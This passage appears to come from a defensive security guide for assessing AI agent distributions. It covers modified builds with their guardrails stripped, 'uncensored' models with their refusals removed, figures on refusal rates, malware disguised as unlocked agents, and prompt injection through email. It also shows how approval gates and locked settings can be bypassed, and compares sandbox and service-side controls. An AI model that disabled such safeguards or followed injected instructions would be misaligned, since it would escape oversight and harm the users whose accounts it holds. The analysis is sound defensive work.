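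Such a result shows that the copy refuses less, but not that anyone set out to remove its refusals. TAR raised the SORRY-Bench score by the same 10 points, although its developers were trying to make the model safer. Ordinary fine-tuning for a company's own documents could also reduce refusals. Even a deliberate change may have a defensible purpose, for instance if a hosted model had refused to help with defensive security work. Without the original for comparison, a low refusal rate is even weaker evidence of removal, because some models refuse little as released. Mistral-7B, for example, refused only 44% of the harmful chat requests in Gupta and colleagues' test.

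A model may also give few harmful answers because it lacks the ability to answer, or because someone trained it on the benchmark's public questions. It may refuse the benchmark's requests but accept the same ones in different words. The score also does not show how much fine-tuning the refusals would withstand, since two models can give identical answers before fine-tuning even if one is easier to alter.

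A chat benchmark cannot show what the model will do with tools. The assessor should therefore repeat a sample of the requests with simulated tools that record each call without executing it, and score the calls separately from the replies. The results should include how often the model used a tool for harmless requests. Otherwise, a model like Command R, which made few calls of any kind, would look safer than it is.

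## Recognising a modified distribution

A modified distribution is a version of an agent framework, or a framework bundled with a model, whose safeguards differ from the original's. A refusal benchmark can reveal a change to the model, but someone can weaken an agent's safeguards without changing the model. People can also have good reasons to modify a framework, such as stopping an agent from sending usage data to its developer, so an assessor needs to find out what changed before deciding whether it matters.

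### What each kind of change removes

In the table, a checksum is a short string calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does. A profile is a named set of settings, sometimes with its own instructions for the model.

| What changed | Safeguards lost | Safeguards that survive | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting | Those the setting controls, such as Hermes's approval prompts | Those without an off switch, such as Hermes's fixed blocklist; the model's refusals | An entry in the configuration file; sometimes a warning at startup |
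| The prompt text | Refusals that depend on the instructions | Trained refusals; the approval gate; redaction; isolation | A difference in an instruction file or in the framework's built-in prompt |
| The framework's code | Potentially every in-process safeguard | Trained refusals; isolation set up outside the framework; server-side controls | A difference from the official source code, often with nothing unusual in the configuration |
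| The model | Trained refusals; also the provider's filters, if a local model replaces a hosted one | The approval gate; redaction; isolation | A different model name or checksum; a lower score on a refusal benchmark |
| An added plugin | Potentially every in-process safeguard | Trained refusals; isolation set up outside the framework; server-side controls | An extra file or folder, while the main program matches the official release |
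| An added profile | Whatever its settings and instructions turn off | Safeguards that no setting or instruction controls | An extra profile, which an assessor may overlook if another one is active |

If the framework starts the container itself, modified code can bypass even the container's isolation by running commands on the host.

Plugins and hooks are easier to miss, because a plugin or hook could alter the approval gate in memory while every file of the main program still matched the official release.

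A change to one part can also weaken another. If a distributor replaced the model that reviews Hermes's flagged commands with one that rarely rejects any, the gate would still run but would block fewer of them.

### The rebuilt Claude Code

Anthropic normally distributes Claude Code as a finished program that people can't easily read or edit. On 31 March 2026, version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links the program to its original code. Zscaler, a security company, reports that the file led to a complete copy of the source, about 513,000 lines, and that people copied it to GitHub within hours. Anthropic blamed a packaging mistake and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

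The leak contained the framework but not Claude's weights. According to *Inside Claude Code*, engineers who studied the code found more than 40 tools with permission gates separate from the model. Anyone with the source could edit those gates, but could not use it to change what Claude had learned in training.

A developer published a rebuilt version of Claude Code and advertised it with the words "security-prompt guardrails stripped". Verdent, a company with its own coding agent, analysed the changes. The rebuild removed usage reporting, turned on 54 of 88 hidden features and let users choose among five model providers. It also dropped safety instructions that Claude Code adds to the prompt in some situations. Verdent concluded that the model's behaviour was "not meaningfully different", because Claude's refusals come from its training.

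Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes test results relevant to this claim. The company gave four models the standard Claude Code tools and 49 malicious requests, such as help with creating malware or monitoring someone without their consent. It ran each request ten times, first without added safeguards and then with two prompt measures. These were Claude Code's system prompt with additional instructions, and a reminder, attached to files the model read, to consider whether the file was malicious. Anthropic also used 61 permitted requests, some of them sensitive, to check whether the models still did legitimate work.

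| Model | Malicious requests refused, without added instructions | Malicious requests refused, with them | Permitted requests completed, without them | Permitted requests completed, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.20% | 99.59% | 91.75% | 95.59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.80% | 97.35% | 93.07% | 96.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.06% | 95.10% | 96.56% | 98.20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.39% | 96.73% | 84.92% | 86.07% |

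Most refusals remain without the prompt text, as Verdent says, but "not meaningfully different" is too strong. Opus 4.6 failed to refuse about 82 of 490 attempts without the added instructions and two with them. For Sonnet 4.5, the numbers were 181 and 24.

The instructions also raised the share of permitted requests that each model completed, so removing them to make an agent more helpful may make it slightly less helpful.

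The size of the effect depends on the requests. Without any added safeguards, Opus 4.6 refused 99.3% of 150 prohibited coding requests in a separate test. Newer models may also rely less on reminders. *Claude Code*, an online summary of Anthropic's later test results, gives a refusal rate of 96.72% for Claude Mythos Preview without the file reminder. That figure doesn't show what the model would do without the rest of the prompt.

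Anthropic is independent of Verdent but has an interest in showing that its product's instructions work. It also didn't test the rebuilt version, which may have kept some of the text that Anthropic removed for its test. The 490 attempts repeat only 49 requests, so a different set of requests could give quite different percentages. Still, the gap is large and in the same direction for all four models, which fits Cartagena and Teixeira's results.

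Verdent's argument also depends on the rebuild still using Claude. Users can connect the rebuild to other providers, so an assessor has to check which model it calls before assuming that Claude's training still applies.

### The takedown of 8,100 repositories

Anthropic asked GitHub to remove the leaked code under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic's notice claimed that most forks of the named repository (other users' copies of it) infringed copyright to the same extent, and GitHub disabled the whole network because there were more than 100 forks.

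That network also included forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, a link an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in a statement quoted in TechDefused's *anthropic accidentally triggered github takedowns*. One developer lost access to a fork in which he had only edited a skill. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said the company had not intended to affect legitimate forks.

Anthropic narrowed its takedown request within hours to one repository and 96 forks (Jenkins, 2026, *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*). GitHub restored the rest, almost 99% of the repositories it had disabled. Takedowns that affect many repositories are common on GitHub. In 2025, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories, an average of about 18 each.

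An assessor learns little about a distribution's contents from finding that GitHub once disabled its repository. A repository that stayed online does not deserve more trust, because Zscaler found the leaked code in hundreds of public repositories after the first takedown notices.

The takedown also did not cover Claw-Code, a Python rewrite of Claude Code's core that the developer Sigrid Jin made overnight using OpenAI's Codex. Jenkins notes that no court has decided whether such a rewrite infringes copyright. Because the rewrite is in another programming language, a line-by-line comparison with the original would show almost nothing in common, so an assessor has to review its safeguards from scratch.

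### Malware in "unlocked" versions

Attackers used the leak of Claude Code's source to spread malware disguised as "unlocked" versions of the program, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026). Zscaler found one of these fake versions in a repository near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". The publisher promised a working rebuild with enterprise features and no message limits. The download instead installed Vidar, which steals information such as saved passwords, and GhostSocks, which lets attackers route their internet traffic through the victim's machine.

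By 7 April the repository had 838 stars and 1,060 forks, according to Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026), so popularity is poor evidence that a build is safe. By then people had downloaded the latest version of the malware 533 times, and the total was probably higher because the attackers had replaced earlier versions. Trend Micro traced the campaign back to February and found it had imitated more than 25 software brands, so the leak was only one of several lures.

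This kind of malware is easy to hide in agent software. People expect an agent to run commands, read files and contact outside servers, so they may not suspect a malicious build that does the same. They may also have given the agent keys for a model, a mail account and a code host. The approval gate does not stop the malware, because it checks the actions the model requests, and the malware is part of the program the user started.

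A modified build carries risks even when its developer is honest. The rebuilt Claude Code is a snapshot of version 2.1.88 and doesn't automatically receive Anthropic's later security fixes. Zscaler warns that access to the source makes it easier to exploit flaws in the program, including known ones that let a malicious project run commands or steal keys. Users of the rebuild have to track and apply these fixes themselves or trust its developer to do so.

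Installing from an official source reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. On the day of the leak, attackers put malicious versions of axios, a widely used software package, on the public registry that distributes Claude Code. People who installed or updated Claude Code through that registry during a period of about three hours may have received one. An inventory should therefore record the installation date and the versions of any packages installed with the program.

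### Ajax and Odysseus

Unlike the rebuilt Claude Code, Ajax changes the model itself. Felix Kjellberg, the YouTuber known as PewDiePie, is making Ajax for Odysseus, his agent workspace. NDTV Sports' *What Is Odysseus?* describes Odysseus as open-source, self-hosted software. It runs agents with tools, email and research features, on local models or outside services.

Ajax is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B. According to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils 'uncensored' Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, Kjellberg intends it as an always-on assistant for searching, browsing, email and calendars. He says on Ajax's web page that he removed the model's refusals, and asks people to use it responsibly.

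He says he drew the line at harm to other people or oneself. On his lawyer's advice, he also described the model as "not designed to provide dangerous actionable instructions", giving nuclear weapons as an example. The limits in practice are unclear. An assessor can't tell which requests a model refuses from a description of what it is designed for, and would have to test it to find out whether the remaining refusals work.

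Nobody outside the project could run that test at the start of October. The Free Press Journal's *PewDiePie Says OpenAI Banned Him Twice While He Built Ajax* reports that on 2 October 2026 Ajax had been announced but was not yet available to download. It had no final model card (a document describing a model and its tests), no public benchmark results and no confirmed licence for its weights. Kjellberg also planned to train the model further and then remove its refusals again, so the released version could differ from the one he showed.

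Kjellberg says OpenAI banned him twice while he was working on Ajax. An email he showed gave "distillation" as the reason for one ban, meaning that he had used the output of OpenAI's model to train his own. The bans concerned how he obtained training data, so they are not evidence of how safe Ajax is. They also could not stop him from altering an Alibaba model on his own computer.

If Ajax works as described, an Odysseus user who switches to it will lose most of the model's trained refusals but keep any approval gate, redaction or isolation around the model. Those safeguards will matter more, because an agent that handles email reads messages from strangers, and a model without refusals may be more willing to follow a harmful instruction hidden in one.

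### Counts of altered models

Models like Ajax are usually labelled "uncensored", and several groups have counted them on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The largest recent count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and lists 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and can run on ordinary computers. The average is 2.4 copies per original, but the copies are unevenly spread. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals.

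This count is good evidence of supply. For most of the period, people published about 89 new originals a month. The rate rose to about 338 a month after software that automates the alteration came out in late 2025. Other accounts hold so many copies that deleting an original does little to make a model unavailable. An assessor may also find a copy that has passed through several accounts and no longer has its developer's documentation.

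10a Labs counted repositories, not unique sets of weights, so the count doesn't show how many different models exist. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 candidates in a single pass, and nobody measured how often it was wrong. A model with the label may still refuse some requests. In earlier work by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites, such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or under 2%. 10a Labs found a similar number, 12,360, but it counted repositories of all kinds and used a different period and method, so the two counts don't show a trend. Only 16.52% of the uncensored models carried Hugging Face's label for content not suitable for all audiences, so an assessor can't treat the absence of a warning on a model's page as evidence that its refusals are intact.

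Neither count measures use. The models in the 2025 study averaged 15,461 downloads, but the tenth most downloaded had more than 2.5 million, so a typical model probably had far fewer than the average. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, points out that automated systems inflate download counts by fetching the same model repeatedly. Downloads can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and run it for thousands of people. The report nevertheless finds that downloads correlate strongly with the other usage data available, so they give a rough idea of which models are popular.

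10a Labs also looked for software that uses these models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, again using a classification method that had not been checked. The projects averaged about seven stars, which suggests that many have few users, and some only recommend an uncensored model. The count shows that developers are building on such models, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm.

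### Scans of exposed model servers

A scan of the internet can find models that people are running, but only on servers that anyone can reach. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 with the internet-scanning company Censys, covers Ollama, a popular program for running local models. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but over 293 days the researchers found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries that anyone could reach.

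At least 201 of the servers, or about 0.1%, used standard prompt text that removes safety guardrails. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because it could see only the prompts that servers revealed. The count also excludes servers that run a model with altered weights and an ordinary prompt, so it can't be used to estimate how many local models have had their refusals removed.

More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which SentinelLABS treats as a sign that the systems can execute code and reach other services. The number of working agents is probably smaller, because some of these servers may have no framework connected to run the tool calls. The total of 175,108 also includes every host seen over the whole period, and 36% of them appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts appeared persistently and accounted for most of the activity.

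The scan is strongest as evidence of careless configuration, because a correctly configured private server would not appear in it, whatever model it ran. When taking inventory, an assessor can also check whether anyone outside the machine can reach the model server directly, since that would let them bypass the framework's list of permitted users.

### Checking a distribution

The first four steps don't require running the distribution, which matters because a malicious build may steal the passwords on that machine the first time it starts.

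1. Record where the copy came from, who published it, its version, its installation date and its checksum. Use the original project's own website to confirm that the publisher is genuine. If the project signs its releases, check the signature.
2. Get the official release of the same version from the original project and compare all the files, including the built-in instructions and the list of packages the program installs. Look first at differences in the code for approvals, redaction, startup and network connections.
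3. Compare the model's files with the checksums from its original developer.
4. Compare the settings with the defaults for that version. List every profile, plugin, skill and hook, and find out who added each one.
5. Start the distribution in a disposable virtual machine with no real credentials, and record its outgoing connections.
6. In the same virtual machine, test the gate with a disposable folder, test redaction with a dummy key, and compare the model's refusals with those of the published original.

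A valid signature shows that the holder of the signing key released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may still be unsafe. A missing signature is a warning sign only if the original project normally signs its releases.

The comparison in step 2 is harder when the distributor supplies only a finished program. Clean source code published next to the download proves little, because the program may have been built from different code. The assessor can build the program from that source and use that build instead, or treat the download as unverified.

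Checksums are similarly limited with models, because a compressed copy never matches the original's checksum, even if its refusals are intact. The assessor can look for an official copy in the same format, or compress the original in the same way and compare how the two compressed copies behave.

The rebuilt Claude Code would fail the first step because Anthropic never published it. Ajax could pass that step if the copy came from Kjellberg himself. Comparing Ajax with Qwen3.5-9B would show its altered refusals, along with the other changes he made in training.

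If the main program matches the official release but the approval gate doesn't stop a test deletion, the likely causes are a setting, an allowlist entry or a plugin. If the code and model both match but the agent refuses less than expected, the assessor should look at the agent's instructions. A difference in the code that nobody can explain is reason enough not to install the distribution, even if it passes every test.

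A build can pass the tests in step 6 and still contain malware. A program that copies browser passwords could leave the approval gate and redaction working, and one that waits a week before acting would also go unnoticed in a brief check of its network connections. If a suspicious build has already run on a machine with real credentials, the operator should disconnect that machine and replace the credentials from a different one.

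## Confining the agent from outside its process

An operator who can't rule out malicious code in a build can still limit what that code can access. A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the request against the permissions of the program's account and sandbox. A plugin that rewrites Hermes's approval gate doesn't change the kernel, so it still can't open files that those permissions block.

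The limit applies equally whether the cause is an injected instruction, a mistake by the model or a fault in the framework's code. It can fail if the kernel has an exploitable flaw or the administrator has misconfigured it. It also doesn't protect anything the agent has permission to use, so an agent that may write to a folder can delete everything in it, however strict the sandbox is otherwise.

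### Isolating the terminal or the whole agent

In its July policy, Nous Research describes two ways to confine Hermes. With terminal isolation, Hermes stays on the host but sends shell commands to a container, a cloud sandbox or another computer. This also confines the file tools, because they work through the same shell. With whole-process wrapping, Hermes and every program it starts run inside the sandbox. Operators can do this with Hermes's own Docker image or with OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents.

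| Part of the agent | With terminal isolation | With whole-process wrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and file tools | Confined | Confined |
| Scripts run by the code-execution tool | Run on the host | Confined |
| Local MCP servers | Run on the host | Confined |
| Plugins, hooks and skills | Run on the host, inside Hermes | Confined |
| Hermes's own keys | On the host, where plugins and skills can read them | In the sandbox, where plugins and skills can read them, unless a separate store holds them |
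| Mounted folders, forwarded keys and reachable services | Exposed | Exposed |

The code-execution tool is the most serious gap in terminal isolation, because the model can use it without anyone installing anything. If an attacker finds nothing useful in the container, an injected instruction could direct the model to write a script that runs on the host instead. Nous Research does not count this as a vulnerability, because it never claimed that terminal isolation confines such scripts.

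According to the policy, terminal isolation suits an operator who worries about destructive commands but trusts what the agent reads. The policy's supported arrangement is whole-process wrapping for agents that read web pages, incoming email, shared channels or the output of untrusted MCP servers, and for production and shared deployments. However, Nous Research's security documentation recommends a container for the terminal when operators run a messaging gateway in production. The policy's advice is safer, because a gateway takes in other people's text and a terminal container leaves the gateway's scripts and plugins on the host.

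An assessor can tell the two arrangements apart by asking the agent to read a harmless file on the host, outside every mounted folder, first with a shell command and then with a script in the code-execution tool. If only the script succeeds, the operator has isolated only the terminal.

### Choosing the limits

**A separate user account** is the simplest improvement over running the agent under the operator's own login. The kernel blocks the agent from the operator's private files, including saved logins in the home folder. The agent can still read files open to every account and connect to the internet. The account should not have administrator rights, because an administrator can override file permissions.

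**A container** gives the agent its own view of the file system. Hermes starts its Docker containers with only three of the special powers that Linux gives an administrator, all of which help with file ownership and permissions. It prevents programs from gaining further privileges and allows at most 256 processes, so a program that keeps copying itself (a fork bomb) can't overwhelm the machine. By default, each container gets one processor core, 5 GB of memory and 50 GB of disk, though the disk limit works only on some systems. A container shares the host's kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let a program escape.

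**A virtual machine or separate computer** has its own kernel, which makes an escape harder. Hermes can send its shell commands to another computer over SSH, a protocol for remote login. This keeps the commands away from the messaging connections, but plugins and code-execution scripts still run on the first computer. To confine those too, an operator has to run the whole agent on the second computer. Even then, the agent can damage accounts it can log in to. Running Summer Yue's agent on its own Mac mini did not protect her email.

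**Mounted folders** are folders on the host that the operator makes available inside a container. If the agent only needs to read a folder, the operator can mount it read-only or supply a copy. By default, Hermes also keeps each container's working and home folders on the host so that files survive between sessions, including anything harmful that an injected command leaves there. Hermes has a temporary mode that discards these folders when it cleans up the container.

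**Outbound network rules** determine where stolen data can go. Docker normally lets containers connect to the internet, and the basic security options Nous Research lists for Hermes's containers don't change this. Hermes's website blocklist applies to the agent's web and browser tools but not to shell commands. On a rented cloud server, the operator should also block the metadata service, an internal address that may provide credentials for the server's cloud account. Hermes's web tools block requests to it, but the terminal doesn't.

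**Credentials** can undo the other limits. Nous Research warns that code in a container can read any variable the operator forwards and send it elsewhere. Some skills also mount files, such as the Google login token for a mail account. Hermes mounts these files read-only, so code in the container can't change them but can still copy them. A credential broker can keep some real keys out of the container.

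### When skipping approvals in a container is a mistake

Hermes skips its dangerous-command check in containers and cloud sandboxes, because commands there supposedly can't harm the host. It keeps the check for commands sent to another computer over SSH. Skipping the check makes sense for a disposable container that holds nothing of value, where a prompt about deleting a temporary folder would only distract the user.

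The reasoning fails if the operator has mounted a folder with write access, because deleting the folder's contents in the container deletes the real files. It also fails if the container holds a key that a command could use to delete something outside it, such as a code repository or a cloud database. If the network is open, a command can upload everything in the container without triggering a prompt.

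Besides writing deny rules, the operator can run the whole agent in a sandbox and leave its terminal setting on local. That setting determines whether Hermes checks commands, so the approval prompts should still protect against accidents, while the sandbox limits the damage.

### How OpenShell confines a whole agent

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes limits on network connections, files, processes and calls to the model. The operator sets these limits in a policy file outside the agent, so changing Hermes's code does not change them.

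Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent try to upload a document to an unfamiliar website. The sandbox has its own network, and the only way out is through a proxy, a program that relays connections, so a process can't get out by ignoring the proxy settings. The proxy checks the destination, the port and the program that opened the connection against the policy. It also records a fingerprint of each program on first use and refuses the connection if someone replaces the program later in the session. The website isn't in the policy, so the proxy blocks the upload and shows the request to the operator.

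If the operator approves, the website stays reachable until someone destroys the sandbox and creates a new one. One careless approval can therefore affect a lot of later work. NVIDIA also warns that every permitted destination is a possible route for stolen data, including the ones the agent needs for its job.

The table gives the defaults in a June 2026 copy of the guide. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema*, the operator can change the network rules while the sandbox is running but has to recreate the sandbox to change the file limits or the process's user account.

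| Layer | Default | What an assessor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Blocks every destination not in the policy | Whether OpenShell enforces rules about individual requests or only logs violations |
| Files | Makes system folders read-only and working folders writable; blocks the rest | Whether the kernel applied the limits |
| Processes | Runs the agent without administrator rights and blocks risky requests to the kernel | Whether extra protection against container escape is on, where the system supports it |
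| Model calls | Adds the provider's key outside the sandbox | Whether the network rules also allow a direct connection to the provider |

Two of these defaults are weaker than they look. For connections to permitted destinations, OpenShell by default checks only the destination and the program that opened the connection. The operator can add rules about individual requests, for example to let the agent read from a service but not write to it, but OpenShell starts in a mode that logs violations without blocking them. NVIDIA recommends using this mode to find out what the agent needs, then switching to enforcement. An assessor who sees strict rules should therefore also check the mode.

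The file limits depend on Landlock, a Linux feature that older kernels lack. If Landlock isn't available, OpenShell by default starts the sandbox without those limits and records a high-severity warning. The agent can then reach any file that its user account can. A stricter setting stops the sandbox from starting unless the kernel can apply every limit.

Ordinary wrapping leaves the provider's key in the sandbox next to the plugins. OpenShell addresses this weakness by routing model calls separately through a special internal address and adding the key on the host. If the operator also lists the provider as an ordinary destination, the agent could contact it directly with another key, such as one an attacker supplied.

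### Summarising a mailbox in three set-ups

Suppose an operator asks Hermes to summarise a mailbox. The agent holds a Google token that can read, send and delete mail, and the model follows an attacker's instructions hidden in one of the messages. The outcomes below are deductions from the documentation, not test results.

| Set-up | What the attacker's instructions can reach | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
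| Shell commands run on the host | The mailbox and everything the operator's account can read or change | The attacker steals the mail, personal files and saved logins, and leaves code that runs again later |
| The terminal runs in a container with the token mounted and an open network | The mailbox and the container; also the host, through the code-execution tool | The attacker steals or deletes the mail and writes to the operator's contacts; with the code-execution tool, the first outcome is possible too |
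| The whole agent runs in OpenShell, with enforced rules that allow only reading from the mail service | The mailbox, for reading only | The agent gives a false summary, and the operator acts on it, for example by paying a forged invoice |

Moving the terminal into a container protects the operator's other files from shell commands, but it does little to protect the mail. The token has to be in the container for the task to work, and the network is open. Hermes also doesn't ask for approval before running a command there that deletes messages.

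In the third set-up, the proxy blocks requests to send or delete mail even though the token permits both, provided the operator has switched from logging to enforcement. If the rules only log violations, the attacker could forward the mail to another address and then delete it, as in the second set-up.

The rules also work only if the mail service uses different web requests for reading and sending. If the agent connects through IMAP, an older mail protocol, OpenShell can permit or block the connection but can't tell reading from deleting. The third row applies when the operator reads the summary on the same machine. If the agent delivers the summary through a messaging app instead, it needs permission to post there, and the attacker might be able to have the mail sent to a different chat on the same app.

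No sandbox can prevent the false summary, because the operator asked for a summary. If the model is hosted, the provider also receives the text of the mail in all three set-ups.

### Settings an employer can lock

In an organisation, the person who runs the agent often doesn't administer the machine, so the employer can lock settings that a private operator could change. Claude Code and Codex both support locked settings.

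Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* (August 2026 copy) describes settings that override an employee's own. An administrator can forbid bypass mode, which skips permission prompts, and make Claude Code ignore permission rules that employees or their projects add. Another setting limits sandboxed network access to the administrator's list of websites. Anthropic's documentation on permission modes describes a similar setting that forbids auto mode, so an employer can also require a person to answer the prompts.

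OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, in a June copy, describes similar requirements for Codex. An administrator can list the permitted approval policies and sandbox modes, leaving out the policy under which Codex never asks for approval and the mode that gives it full access to the machine. If an employee chooses a forbidden value, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies them. OpenAI also offers managed defaults, but employees can change those during a session, so an assessor should check whether the organisation uses requirements or defaults. OpenAI's *Permissions*, from July, adds that an administrator can list the permission profiles employees may select, and that Codex then denies every other profile, including any that a later version introduces.

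Locking the sandbox mode protects more than locking the approval policy. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces Codex's local sandbox, which by default blocks network access and allows writing only in the current workspace. An approval policy only guarantees that someone sees a prompt, and people often approve harmful requests. On Windows, however, an administrator's ban on reading certain files applies to Codex's own file tools but not to shell commands.

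Hermes has an administrator layer too. Nous Research's *Managed scope* describes a system folder whose settings override the user's. The approval mode is an ordinary setting, so an administrator can probably lock it there, but would need to test whether this also blocks the single-session bypass.

### Why the lock binds an employee but not the owner

These locks rely on file permissions. The administrator puts the rules file in a system folder, where the kernel lets ordinary accounts read it but not change it. This stops an employee without administrator rights, but someone who owns the machine normally has those rights and can edit or delete the file. Device-management software can restore the file on a schedule, but an owner who controls the machine can usually remove that software too.

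Rules that arrive over the internet are weaker. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, in a November 2026 copy, calls this method "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a device that the organisation doesn't manage, an employee can get around the rules without administrator rights. If Claude Code can't fetch the rules and has no saved copy, it starts without them by default, unless Anthropic requires them for that organisation. An administrator can set it not to start in that case. Codex also continues without its online rules if it can't fetch them and has no valid saved copy.

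The two products combine online and local rules differently. Codex fills any gaps in the online rules from the local file, so a strict file still protects a machine when the fetch fails. Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores nearly everything in the others. An organisation with a strict file on every machine could therefore lose most of its protection by adding one unrelated setting online. From version 2.1.242, administrators can set Claude Code to combine the sources, and its status screen lists the ones it skipped. An assessor should read that screen in an ordinary employee's account and confirm that the forbidden mode is unavailable there.

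Even a correctly locked setting applies only to the program that reads it. Anthropic notes that managed settings don't cover a developer who calls the model from another tool. Some Claude Cowork sessions run in a virtual machine that doesn't contain the employer's local policy file. Many systems let employees run programs from their own home folders, so an employee could run a copy of an open framework such as Hermes, modified to ignore the administrator's folder.

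To cover those cases, the employer has to restrict which programs employees can run, or limit which files and network connections any program running under the employee's account can use. An employee without administrator rights can't avoid those limits by switching to another agent.

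## Controls that do not depend on the operator

An operator who owns the machine and runs the model locally can edit the approval gate, replace the model and delete any rules file, so no safeguard inside the installation can stop them. But most actions that affect other people go through a service that someone else runs, such as a bank, a mail provider or a code host. An assessor can find the remaining controls by tracing an action from the machine through each outside party and noting what that party checks.

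### What a service can enforce

A service checks requests on its own servers. It can record which account sent a request, what the request would change and how many others the account has sent that day. It usually can't detect whether an approval gate ran on the operator's machine, but its limits apply equally to an unmodified agent, a modified one and a person sending requests by hand.

Account permissions determine what an account can do. For example, an account may be allowed to read a mailbox but not delete anything in it. Rate limits cap how often the account can act. With mandatory second-person review, the service holds an action until someone else approves it from their own account. The service can also revoke a key, which disables every copy, even those nobody has found. But revocation depends on someone noticing the problem, and GitGuardian found that most leaked credentials keep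 working for years.

These controls restrict an operator only if someone else administers the account or the resource it gives access to. An operator who owns a code repository can remove its rules as easily as the agent's approval gate.

### Overwriting a protected branch

Suppose the agent has write access to a software project that other people administer, and it tries to force-push its own version of the main branch, the project's shared line of code. A force push replaces the branch's history, which can remove other people's work from the shared copy.

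An agent's approval gate might hold a force push if a rule covers it, but an agent without the gate would send the push straight away. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a branch protection rule by default blocks force pushes to the branch and prevents anyone from deleting it. GitHub enforces branch protection on its own servers, so the push fails whatever the operator has removed from the agent.

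An ordinary push could still add harmful code, so the project can require reviews. GitHub then accepts changes from collaborators only through a pull request that enough people with write access have approved. The agent can open the pull request, but it can't approve it from another person's account. The review doesn't protect the project if the operator controls two accounts with write access, because one could approve the other's changes.

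The exemption for administrators is a more common gap. According to an older copy of the documentation, GitHub doesn't apply these restrictions to a repository's administrators unless someone chooses to include them. An agent with an administrator's key could therefore overwrite the branch. Including administrators helps prevent mistakes, but they can still change the rule, so the project should give agents accounts without administrator rights.

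To test this without risking the real code, project administrators can create a throwaway branch with the same rule and ask the agent to force-push to it from its usual account. GitHub should reject the push even when the agent's own approvals are off.

### Sending a payment

An unmodified Hermes asks for approval before it gives payment card details to a web page, even when other approvals are off. An operator can remove that check by editing the code, but this doesn't remove the bank's own check. EU payment law generally requires banks to confirm an online payment with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a registered phone, and to tie the confirmation to the amount and the payee. Exceptions include some small payments and some payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted.

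How much a bank's confirmation step helps depends on whose money it is. If the operator has stolen someone's banking password, the agent still needs the victim's phone to confirm a transfer. If the money belongs to a company that requires two people to approve each transfer, the operator needs a colleague to approve it too. If the account is the operator's own, the confirmation protects them from an injected instruction but doesn't limit what they can do on purpose. That protection weakens if the confirmation codes arrive on the computer the agent controls, because the agent may be able to read them.

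A bank's confirmation also does little when the victim makes the payment, because someone who believes a forged invoice will confirm the transfer on their own phone. The victim's defence is to check the request with the supplier by another route, such as a telephone number they already had. Cryptocurrency payments may not involve a bank, and whoever holds the private key can usually send the money without anyone else's approval.

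A customer whose own agent pays the wrong person may have to bear the loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that, at JPMorgan, the customer bears losses caused by an AI agent.

### Sending bulk mail

Few approval rules cover mail, and in Hermes a command that sends messages would probably run without a prompt. Removing the approval step therefore changes little for mail, because the provider's limits are the main restriction on sending.

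Suppose the operator wants to message 50,000 strangers through a provider that allows 500 messages per account per day and suspends an account after 20 spam reports. If one recipient in 50 reports the message, an account would last about two days and send about 1,000 messages, reaching 2% of the list. The operator would need about 50 accounts to reach everyone, which is expensive if the provider requires a telephone number or payment for each one.

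An operator can avoid the cap by running their own mail server, but the recipients' providers still decide what to deliver. They can check whether the server has permission to use the domain in the sender's address, and they can block servers that have sent spam before or have no sending history. A new server that suddenly sends 50,000 messages is likely to have most of them filtered.

These limits work against high-volume sending. An agent that sends ten carefully written messages a day to selected people would stay below any practical cap, and its messages might look like ordinary correspondence, so stopping them depends on the recipients.

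| Action | Check on the operator's side | Check that remains when it is gone | Who can lift the remaining check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a protected branch | Approval gate, if a rule covers the command | The code host's ban on force pushes; required reviews | The repository's administrators | A push with an administrator's key; a harmful change that a reviewer accepts |
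| Sending a payment | Approval before the agent uses a card | The bank's confirmation; a second approver on a company account | The account holder, for trusted payees; the company | A payment the victim confirms; many cryptocurrency transfers |
| Sending bulk mail | Often none | Sending caps; account suspension; filtering by recipients' providers | The mail providers | Small numbers of targeted messages |

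### Agents that identify themselves

Services could set separate rules for agents if they could recognise them. Programs now usually identify themselves with a line of text in their web requests, which anyone can copy. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a stronger method. One author works at Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, and the other at Google.

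Under the proposal, an agent's developer or operator creates a pair of keys. The public key is stored in a directory at a standard web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes a header that gives the directory's location. The service fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

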